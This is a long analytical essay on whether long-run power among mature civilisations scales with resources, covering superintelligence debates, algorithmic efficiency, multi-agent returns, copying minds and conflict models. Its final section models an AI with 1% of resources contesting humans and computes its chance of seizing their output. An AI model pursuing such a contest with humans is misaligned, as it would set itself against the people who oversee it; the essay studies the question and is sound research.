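In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. He thinks it is a mistake to worry that such machines would be to humans as humans are to insects.

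In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considered the objection that a mind might need special hardware for some kinds of thought. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight. Since that part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, an artificial device that produced the same ones could replace it. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand something as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is hardware, people can add hardware, and if it is software, people can learn.

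Between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't reliably total a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether all of them could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that faulty hardware can't be the cause in such a large group, and that they lack a culture and a set of ideas that they could in principle acquire. When Patel pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some trait the twins share that nobody has identified. That is possible, but an unidentified trait could explain away almost any finding, so this part of his position is difficult to test.

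Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* takes the other side. A quality superintelligence, in his sense, can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than humans at the work they can do. He distinguishes it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, and from a collective one, which is made up of many smaller minds. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, he argues by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals and the gap between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it.

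A reply in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects to Deutsch's phrase "apart from speed and memory". It argues that only a machine with infinite memory that anyone can reprogram without limit is truly universal. Humans have finite memories and can't wipe their brains and load something else, so the amount of memory they have limits which theories they can entertain, and that is a difference in kind. Quantum computing, Deutsch's own field, illustrates how much such limits matter. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer, but the time the known general methods take grows exponentially with the size of the quantum computer. By Deutsch's account, a mind that needed 10⁵⁰ years to have a certain thought would be limited only in speed, but in practice it would never have the thought.

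Experiments on human understanding probably can't settle this. If people failed to grasp a much smarter machine's explanation after years of trying, Deutsch could say that they still lacked some background idea. A better test would take two AI designs, one clearly superior, and measure how many times as much time and memory the inferior one needs to match the other as problems get harder. If the ratio stays around ten, Deutsch is right for practical purposes, and a party can make up for a worse design by using more computing resources. If the ratio keeps growing, the better design is superior in Bostrom's sense, and at some point no realistic amount of resources will close the gap.

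The dispute matters less for premise 1 than one might expect, because both men think minds can change. Deutsch says people can augment themselves to match any other entity. Bostrom distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, which is what it can do as it is, from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it can do by first building a different mind. He thinks all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. So if quality superintelligence is possible, a mature civilisation without it could build it. The exceptions are parties that can't change and parties that refuse to because they value something the better design would destroy.

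### How unequal designs are now

The sixfold yearly saving that Epoch AI estimated shows how far the present is from that state. Its researchers worked out the capability of 179 models from their scores on 38 benchmarks, and related it to training compute with the equation

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, which measures how much extra compute helps, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, where the training recipe stayed the same. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Better algorithms therefore account for a little over half of the 0.55 units that the frontier gains each year.

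The estimate is uncertain because k is uncertain. The three families give yearly compute savings ranging from none to fiftyfold. For the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, the central figure was ninefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets savings of 16 to 60 times a year by tracking the model that used the least compute to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the same post objected that a few models, such as Grok 3, drive this result. Their makers had used extra compute to make up for poor algorithms, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison. The objection to the number seems fair, but those models also show developers using more resources to compensate for a worse design.

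More recent evidence also favours design. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years. He reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource.

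Gains like these can't continue indefinitely for any fixed capability. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the requirement falls sixfold a year, training would take less than one operation after 34 years, so the requirement must reach a floor before then. This is a better reason than either theorem to expect designs to converge, although it doesn't establish how long they will take to approach the floor, and more ambitious capabilities will have floors of their own.

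Some of the gains credited to algorithms also depend on large amounts of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the kind behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew as training runs got bigger, so the increasing benefit of one idea explained part of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique called mixture of experts, in which each input uses only part of the network, might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

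Davidson asks whether AI systems could improve themselves rapidly without more chips. He concludes that scale-dependence would slow them only a little, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. The effect could be larger for the proportionality view, which compares parties that might differ in size by a factor of a hundred. The larger party could then get more out of each unit of resources even if both had the same designs. It is unclear whether this advantage would persist at maturity, because it might level off far below the scale at which a mature civilisation would operate, which is much larger than today's small training runs.

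### The brain's fixed budget

The unmodified human brain is one existing design that can't use extra power to think faster. It runs on about 20 watts. If eight billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each would have about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than two million billion times what a brain uses, and would think no faster.

Bostrom lists the reasons why machines are different. Their components can switch about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Machines can also have many more components, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and their owners can easily copy and edit them.

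Deutsch would reply that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing, and that better hardware will speed up human thought too. But notebooks and computers work outside the skull, and the brain itself still runs on 20 watts. For a person who keeps an ordinary brain, premise 1 is false however mature technology becomes, and premise 2 holds only for the machines they use. Someone who owned a galaxy could use it for thinking only by handing the work to other minds or by moving their own mind onto different hardware.

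## What extra computation buys: speed, depth and copies

A mature mind wouldn't be limited to the 20 watts a human brain uses and could use all the energy it owned. If one such mind had a thousand times as much computation as another with the same design, it would almost certainly be more capable, but whether it would be a thousand times more capable depends on the task.

### A thousand times more computation

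Some work consists of separate tasks, such as checking a billion X-rays. A mind with a thousand times more computation completes a thousand times as many of these tasks in the same time.

For many problems, the computation required grows faster than the size of the problem. The schoolbook method of matrix multiplication takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the matrix's width, so a thousand times more computation handles matrices only ten times as wide. The gain is smaller for guessing a secret key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so a mind that could just manage to search every 150-bit key could then search keys of about 160 bits.

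Forecasting has similarly poor returns if the system is chaotic, as the weather is. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. A forecast that starts with an error ε has an error of about ε × e^(t/τ) after time t, where τ is the system's error-growth time. Once the error reaches some size D the forecast is useless, so it lasts for

t = τ ln(D/ε).

A thousand times more computation would lengthen a forecast by τ ln 1000, or about seven error-growth times, if it cut the starting error a thousandfold. The gain in weather forecasting is smaller, because halving the distance between a model's points takes eight times as many points and twice as many time steps, which is 16 times the work. A thousandfold increase therefore makes the model only 5.6 times finer. If the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing, the forecast gains less than two error-growth times. Computation also can't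 supply measurements that nobody took. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who studies what advanced AI would do to the economy, guesses that a trillionfold larger economy might add a week or so to local weather forecasts.

The table gives the gain for each kind of work. Its last column compares Christiano's two parties, one of which has 99 times as much as the other.

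| Kind of work | Cost of a job of size n | Gain from 1,000 times more | Gain from 99 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | n | 1,000 times as many | 99 times as many |
| Matrix multiplication | n³ | 10 times as wide | 4.6 times as wide |
| Guessing keys | 2ⁿ | 10 bits longer | 6.6 bits longer |
| Chaotic forecasting (at best) | eⁿ | 6.9 error-growth times | 4.6 error-growth times |

The richer party leads on every row, but on the last two its lead is tiny. The poorer party can cancel the advantage in guessing keys by making its own keys seven bits longer, which takes almost no extra computation. This assumes no method finds keys much faster than trying them all. Cryptographers design ciphers to make this true, but nobody has proved it for any cipher in common use.

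Capability is therefore proportional to resources only for work that divides into separate parts. Much of what a mature civilisation might want divides this way. Twice as much matter and energy can support about twice as many happy people, or make twice as many paperclips. A party that mainly wants to fill its territory with something gets nearly proportional returns, while one that wants to predict its neighbours or break their codes gets much less from extra resources.

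### Speed, and the wait for light

More computation can also bring the same answer sooner. Physics limits how fast a single processor can be, so beyond some point extra resources buy more processors, which help only with the parts of a job that don't have to wait for one another. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the speed-up. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on s processors, the job finishes

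S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When 95% of a job is parallel, a hundred processors finish it about 17 times sooner and a thousand finish it 19.6 times sooner. No number of processors can do better than 20, because the other 5% takes as long as ever. If only half the job is parallel, the limit is 2, as Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, point out.

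Amdahl assumed that the job stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. If the serial part takes up 5% of the time on the big machine, a thousand processors do about 950 times as much work as one processor would in the same time. Amdahl's assumption fits a mind that has one second to decide whether to dodge an attack, while a mind that has a century to design a city is closer to Gustafson's case, because it can choose to design a bigger city.

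Processors that depend on one another also have to wait for signals. Light takes 42 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, 8 minutes to get from the Sun to the Earth, and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, the 42 milliseconds would feel like 12 hours and the 8 minutes like nearly 16 years.

Even a one-litre computer would face communication delays. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross it. At Lloyd's conservative figure of 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of ordinary matter, the machine would perform about 3 × 10³⁰ operations in that time. Most of its parts would therefore have to work most of the time without new information from the rest.

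A mind is integrated to the extent that its parts can use one another's results. The further apart the parts are, the less often they can exchange results. A very large mind can therefore do a lot of thinking at once, but long chains of thought that draw on the whole mind are slow. This problem is worse for cold computers, which have to be very large. Signals would take about 28 minutes to cross a shell around the Sun at 300 kelvin and more than six months to cross one at 3 kelvin, so parts of the colder shell could exchange results thousands of times less often.

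The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take about eight and a half years. Someone who owned both stars would therefore have two separate minds exchanging messages, and someone who owned the galaxy would have about a hundred billion. These minds could still share any job that splits into independent parts. In a search for a cryptographic key, for example, each star could try its own portion of the possibilities and report only if it succeeded. But a second star would hardly speed up a long argument in which each step depends on the one before.

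There are two ways around this delay, both very slow. One is to accept it. The cosmic background will take 270 billion years to cool to 10⁻⁸ kelvin, and a signal could cross the galaxy 2.7 million times in that period, so a galaxy-sized mind could eventually think quite deeply if nobody disturbed it. The other is to drag the stars closer together. The stars of the Milky Way have about 60 billion times the mass of the Sun, and a ball of that mass would collapse into a black hole unless it was more than about two light-weeks across. Packing them almost that tightly would cut the delay from 100,000 years to about two weeks, but moving the stars would take at least tens of thousands of years, and such a compact machine would have great trouble getting rid of its heat.

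### Copies

A party can avoid most of the waiting by running many minds that do separate work. Once minds are software, the number it can run is

N = R / c,

where R is its supply of resources and c is the cost of running one mind. If every mind used 20 watts, as a brain does, the Sun could power about 1.9 × 10²⁵ of them.

Shulman does a similar calculation for the Earth alone. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. If people captured 5% or 10% of it, there would be over a million watts for each person alive, enough to run 50,000 artificial minds that each used as little power as a human brain. These minds wouldn't sleep, go to school or retire. At $100 an hour, which millions of Americans earn, each mind would do nearly a million dollars' worth of work a year, and one person's 50,000 would do roughly $50 billion's worth. He estimates that about two billion times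 as much energy is available in the rest of the solar system.

Those prices couldn't last. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out what would happen to wages if workers were this easy to copy. He imagines that engineers can scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The resulting "em", short for emulation, has the original person's skills and memories, and its owner can copy it as easily as any other file. Employers would look for the people whose copies work best, and Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand humans.

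Suppose hardware, power and cooling for an em cost $1 an hour and its work sells for $100. Anyone who runs another copy gains $99 an hour, so people keep adding copies. The work of each new copy is worth a little less than that of the one before, and wages fall until they barely cover the $1. Running ems faster wouldn't prevent this, because Hanson thinks an em running ten times as fast would cost about as much as ten ordinary ones. He expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities, partly because fast minds can't tolerate long signal delays. Ordinary humans can't live on such wages, so in his scenario they live on what they own.

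Economists who have studied human-level AI reach related conclusions by different routes.

- Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* relies on diminishing returns. If the number of AI workers grows much faster than the supply of things they work with, such as railways, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall.
- Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, finds that total output eventually becomes a linear function of compute and labour. A person's work is then worth the compute that it saves. People may still earn something, but the share of income that goes to labour shrinks towards zero as compute grows.
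- The economist Anton Korinek takes a longer historical view in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*. For most of history land was scarce and workers were easy to replace, and the Industrial Revolution reversed this. Labour that can be reproduced at will would reverse it again, and he thinks wages may rise for a while before they collapse.

If workers earn only what it costs to run them, the rest of what they produce goes to whoever owns the energy, matter and land they use. Shulman expects that even old factories and machines could lose value relative to natural resources. He isn't worried that ordinary people would starve, because some governments already redistribute close to half of their countries' output, and even a modest share of an economy a thousand times larger would make everyone rich. That prediction is only about comfort, and it depends on governments choosing to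 keep sharing.

The prediction about wages could fail if a law forbade copying, or if the owner of an unusually good mind kept its software secret and charged for it. Copies of one mind might also easily agree to hold out for better pay, though any rival mind could undercut them. If designs are equal at maturity, nobody can charge for a secret one, so the prediction holds best under the conditions that the proportionality view describes.

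Copying provides some of the best support for the view that control of matter, energy and computation decides long-run power. A surgeon or programmer without land or capital has bargaining power today because few other people can do the job. When anyone with spare energy can run a copy of a surgeon, that bargaining power disappears. The remaining sources of power are energy and, where each mind has a vote or a claim, the number of copies that energy can support.

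Computers haven't yet brought proportional returns. Shulman notes that when the world's computing doubled, the computer industry's revenue historically grew by only about a fifth of a doubling. At that rate, a thousand times more computing brings in about four times as much revenue. He attributes this to computers having done only a small part of the economy's work, so the scarcity of everything else limited the value of extra computing. As machines become able to do every kind of work, he expects the figure to rise from a fifth of a doubling towards a full doubling or more. Japan has a much larger economy than Singapore because it has many times as many people doing the same things, and they don't have to be smarter than Singaporeans. Poor returns to extra computation in weather forecasting don't affect this kind of growth, which comes from adding more workers.

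### What more agents have bought so far

AI companies already run many copies of one model at once. They call each copy an agent if it can use tools and work through a long task by itself.

In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents proved that a fluid initially at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) in the process. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026)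 estimates that a customer would have paid several million.

If all 10,000 agents worked in parallel for the whole 88 hours, they did as much work in less than four days as one agent would do in a century. This doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI published no attempt at the same problem by 1,000 agents or by one agent working for much longer. The staff also helped in other ways. They gave the agents an earlier solution to a related problem, the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. They shared the best ideas between groups and switched to a better version of the model partway through.

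Controlled experiments give a better idea of the returns to extra computation. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents' version passed 51%, and 1,024 agents' version passed 55%. About a thousand times as much computation therefore raised the pass rate by 21 percentage points, or about two for each doubling. The gains in speed were clearer, as 128 agents reached a 30% pass rate within half an hour, while 8 agents needed an hour and a half. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and the last tests are probably the hardest, so this measure may understate how much more the larger group could do.

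Extra attempts that don't communicate are worth even less. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied tasks in which a program scores every attempt and only the best counts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts will be about

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, going from a thousand attempts to a million raises the expected best by only about one and a half standard deviations. The gain would be larger if brilliant attempts were more common than the curve implies, and the curve fitted the data much better for some tasks than for others.

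Cooperation helped a good deal. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On one that involved translating a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form, the best team scored 55 out of 100 and the best single agent scored 19. But larger teams were not always better. On all four tasks that tested both sizes, one team of 100 did worse than one team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Giving an agent more time barely helped on the task where this was compared with cooperation. An agent's average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while two cooperating agents that worked for six hours each scored 5.4 points more than one.

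*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same amount of computation. The teams scored up to 81% higher on financial analysis, where different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the materials and made it. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the stock, though only the agent doing the crafting was needed. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

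Amdahl's law predicts roughly this, and Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law directly. They gave teams of up to five agents twenty programming tasks and varied how many of the tasks depended on one another. Teams gained more speed when more of the tasks were independent. On the most interdependent sets, teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens to finish 1.13 times as fast. Agents that divided up the work themselves were typically slower than one agent alone, because they overwrote each other's files and spent time negotiating.

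Other results from 2026 support this. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did 21% better than a single agent on one task and no better on another. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that parallel systems are sometimes slower than sequential ones. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some cases that number has a fixed limit, and further copies add nothing.

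A team of agents may outperform a single agent just because it uses more computation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. A single agent with the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the company's improvement but took about three times as long. So most of the improvement came from the amount of computation, and the copies mainly saved time.

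Mature minds would presumably coordinate much better than these agents, so the agents' losses from overwritten files and pointless meetings are probably weak evidence of how mature minds would perform. But even perfect coordination wouldn't let a thousand minds take the tenth step of an argument before one of them had taken the ninth, because the tenth depends on the ninth.

### The argument from computational complexity

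An older argument holds that extra intelligence brings small gains for mathematical reasons. Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for many important problems it grows extremely fast even with the best known exact methods. The writer Ramez Naam gave the example of chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard although computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. If designing a mind is similar, he argued, a smarter mind will make little progress. Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted. A mind twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the designer's own intelligence.

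The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to Naam and others in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Their argument, as he reconstructs it, is that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, and anyone can solve hard tasks only when they are small. The best mind could therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, which would earn it only slightly more, and these small gains would never add up to much. He accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks each step is doubtful or false.

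His best point is that the discouraging results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but people have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest. A mind can also change the problem, as when warehouse owners paint lines on the floor for robots that may see badly.

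Branwen also objects that Naam held computation fixed, when an intelligent agent can acquire more. Naam's arithmetic doesn't make sense to him either, since a mind that merely copied itself would already have produced one 100% as intelligent. As animal brains grew, each extra neuron probably helped less than the last, but humans still ended up in control of the planet. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times better at catching mice, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat.

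*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* calls it "a decent heuristic", especially when it deals with average cases and approximate answers. The commenter seems closer to the truth. Approximation works for route planning because a route 0.05% too long is nearly as good as the best one, but an encryption key that is 99% correct does not decrypt the message, and no clever shortcut extends a chaotic forecast much further ahead.

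Naam and Branwen were arguing about whether AI would soon leave humans far behind, and the answer could change at maturity. Branwen says that two minds facing the same steep computing requirements can still be far apart if one has better code and hardware, but mature rivals would have equally good code and hardware. He also says that a mind short of computation can acquire more, but once all of it has been claimed, one party can gain more only if another ends up with less. Approximation and painted lines would still help, but all parties could use them.

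On hard problems, a mature mind with a lot of computation might be only slightly better than one with little, much as Naam would expect. If Branwen is right that slight advantages often have large consequences, the difference could still bring gains far out of proportion to its size. His examples all involve competition: a horse that wins by a fraction of a second, an investor with an edge of 1% a year, and a chess program that chooses each move a little better than its opponent.

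## How resource shares turn into wins and losses

Under premise 3, a party with twice its rival's capability gets about twice the influence in a contest between mature minds. In a horse race, by contrast, a slightly faster horse wins the whole prize. Economists who study conflict use a formula in which the proportional result is a special case.

### One formula with very different results

A contest function turns what each side commits to a conflict into its chance of winning, or its share of the prize. The most widely used one is

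p = aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ),

where a and b are the two sides' commitments and p is the first side's chance. At m = 1 the contest is like a lottery in which every unit of resources buys one ticket. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is, and the results depend heavily on it.

| m | Chance for a party with 1% against 99% | Chance for a party with 40% against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 45% |
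| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 23% |

Power is proportional to resources only at m = 1. If m is 2 instead of 0.5, a party with 40% of the resources loses about a third of its chance of winning, while the chance for a party with 1% falls to about one nine-hundredth of what it was. So even a modest error in m would greatly change the answer to Christiano's question about an AI with 1% of the resources.

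There is no special reason for m to equal 1. The survey *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2006) describes a way to derive the formula from luck. Each side's resources are multiplied by a random factor, and the side with the higher result wins. One particular distribution of that factor gives m = 1, and m rises as luck matters less. Mature minds that could plan a conflict in great detail would presumably leave little to luck, which would lower the chances of the side with fewer resources, although that side could bring back some luck by acting unpredictably.

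A decisive contest can also cancel out diminishing returns to computation. For example, the width of the matrices a party can multiply grows as the cube root of its computation. If two parties compete to multiply the widest matrices, their chances of winning are therefore proportional to their computation only when m = 3.

The formula can describe either a 1% chance of getting the whole prize or a guaranteed 1% of it. These are equally good for someone who cares only about the average, but in the first case one party ends up with the whole universe, and 99 times out of 100 the smaller party gets nothing.

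The formula has one odd feature, which is that a side that commits nothing loses everything to a rival with a single soldier. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two commitments:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a))).

He thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where everyone is well informed, and the difference formula suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In one of his examples of the difference formula, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side commits about 66 units. The second commits nothing and still keeps 6.7% of the prize, because the winner can't find and seize it all.

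The difference formula gives the weaker party better odds only while the amounts are small. With the same k, a party with 1 unit against 99 has about a 2% chance of winning. If both sides grow tenfold, the weaker party's share of resources stays the same, but its chance falls to about one in 10¹⁷.

### A test with board games

The best-known evidence for m = 1 comes from the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (April 2021), Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game only by playing against itself. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and varied the size of the networks and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had them play one another in about 700 million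 games.

Jones rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, which converts a rating gap into a chance of winning. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, whatever the size of the board. A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore won about two thirds of the time, which matches the ratio formula at m = 1.

A simple model gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with *a* draws beats a player with *b* draws with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Jones, who credits Christiano with pointing out the model, wondered whether each player in effect has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and wins if the best strategy is in its pool. He said the evidence didn't yet rule out coincidence, and he wanted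 to see other games tested.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did this with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quadrants. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, and the exponent was 0.55 for both games. They also recalculated it for Jones's Hex data and got about 1.3.

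When one player has twice the other's compute, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.3 increases the stronger player's chance of winning only from 67% to 71%. At 99 to 1, the same change cuts the weaker player's chance from 1% to 0.25%, whereas an exponent of 0.55 would make it about 7%. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why the exponent was so much higher for Hex. The cause might be the game itself, or Jones's choice to vary the depth of his networks while they kept theirs fixed. The exponent doesn't seem to depend on difficulty alone, because *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Jones's slope was the same on every board size.

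These figures for 99 to 1 are extrapolations, and they assume that ratings predict results between any two players. Jones points out that this assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In Hex, the advantage of extra compute disappeared once players approached perfect play. The compute needed to play perfectly rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so on a small board a player with little compute could play perfectly and match any player with more. If some conflicts between mature civilisations are simple enough for both sides to solve completely, extra compute won't help the richer side win them.

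Jones also found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. A small party that prepared thoroughly could therefore compete for a while with a larger one that didn't.

All these games give both players equal positions, so compute can buy only better moves. In a war, resources also buy more pieces.

### Armies and the square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for battles in which both sides can fire at a distance. If there are A soldiers on one side and B on the other, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

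dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA,

where α and β measure how effective each soldier is. Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes their right-hand sides equal, so the quantity αA² − βB² never changes during the battle. The side with the larger starting value wins. An army's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law.

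The Dupuy Institute (2018), which studies historical combat, explains that the square law applies when soldiers can see their targets and switch to new ones after each kill. If they know only roughly where the enemy is, their fire hits more people when there are more people to hit, so losses depend on the product of the two sides' numbers. Then αA − βB stays constant, and strength grows only in proportion to numbers. This linear law also describes hand-to-hand fighting, in which most of a large army has to wait its turn.

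Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) gives the example of 500 soldiers who fight two armies of 250, one after the other. At the end, about 354 of the 500 remain under the square law and none under the linear law.

Both laws are much harsher on the smaller side than the lottery is, because between equally good soldiers the larger side always wins, however small its lead. Hirshleifer treats this as what the ratio formula becomes when m is infinite. The two laws differ in how many units the winner loses. When 99 units fight 1, the larger side loses 1 unit under the linear law and about 0.005 under the square law. When 60 fight 40, it loses 40 units under the linear law and about 15 under the square law. So under the linear law, even a side that is certain to lose can destroy as many units as it has, which might deter a stronger neighbour from attacking.

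The square law also makes numbers matter more than design. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* describes simulations by the think tank RAND of an air war between China and the combined forces of the United States and Taiwan. The American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as the Chinese ones. But Chinese missiles hit American and Taiwanese bases, and China flew about 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day. China won many of the simulations. The square of 3.7 is about 14, well above 4.7. Under the linear law, the better aircraft would have had the edge, because 4.7 is greater than 3.7.

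These equations fit real battles poorly. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), nine tests against historical data failed to establish the square law and gave hardly any support to the linear one. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, which used daily records from two huge Second World War battles, found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well and that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well. One likely reason is that a large battle consists of many small fights, each with its own numbers.

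Contest functions have fared only a little better. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates. The economist Sung-Ha Hwang later estimated several versions from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and noted that researchers still disagreed about which form was most plausible. *How does size matter for military success* (Mildenberger and Pietri, 2018) avoided the patchy historical record by using 19,229 battles that players fought in an online virtual world in January 2011. The best predictor was a formula based on the difference between the two forces relative to their size.

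None of this gives a value of m for a conflict between civilisations that command stars. But the estimates, which come from real armies, virtual armies and three board games, differ in both the exponent and the form of the function, so it would be odd if every contest at maturity had m = 1.

### Why the poorer side may gain ground

The calculations so far assume that each side commits everything it has. But resources spent on weapons can't be spent on anything else. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often improve their position because they have more reason to fight, since they have little to give up and a lot to win from the richer side.

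Garfinkel and Skaperdas set this out in a model. Each side divides its resources between weapons and useful production. Everything that the two sides produce goes into one pot, and they contest the pot under the ratio formula. Each side adds weapons until one more unit would cost it as much in lost production as it gains in better odds. If the two are equally productive, both choose the same amount,

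G = (m / (m + 1)) × R,

where R is the average of their resources. With m = 1 and resources of 40 and 60, each side builds 25 units of weapons. That is 62.5% of what the poorer side has and 42% of what the richer side has. Each can then expect half of the remaining 50 units, so the richer side's advantage has vanished.

This solution applies only when the poorer side has more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's resources, which is a third when m = 1. Christiano's AI has far less than that, so its best choice is to put its whole single unit into weapons. The humans' best response is to build 9 units of weapons. A tenth unit would improve their odds slightly, but the production they gave up would be worth more than the improvement. The AI then has a 10% chance of taking the 90 units that the humans produce. At m = 2 its chance is still 3%, and it falls below 1% only when m is above about 3.7.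 As Hirshleifer argued, the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only if conflict is decisive enough.

The result depends on the humans wanting something besides victory. They put only 9 units into weapons because they want to consume the other 90. If they cared only about who controls the long-run future, they could put all 99 units into weapons, and at m = 1 the AI's chance would fall back to 1%. The model also assumes that nobody can keep what they produce without fighting for it, so we can infer little from it about a world in which property is mostly secure.

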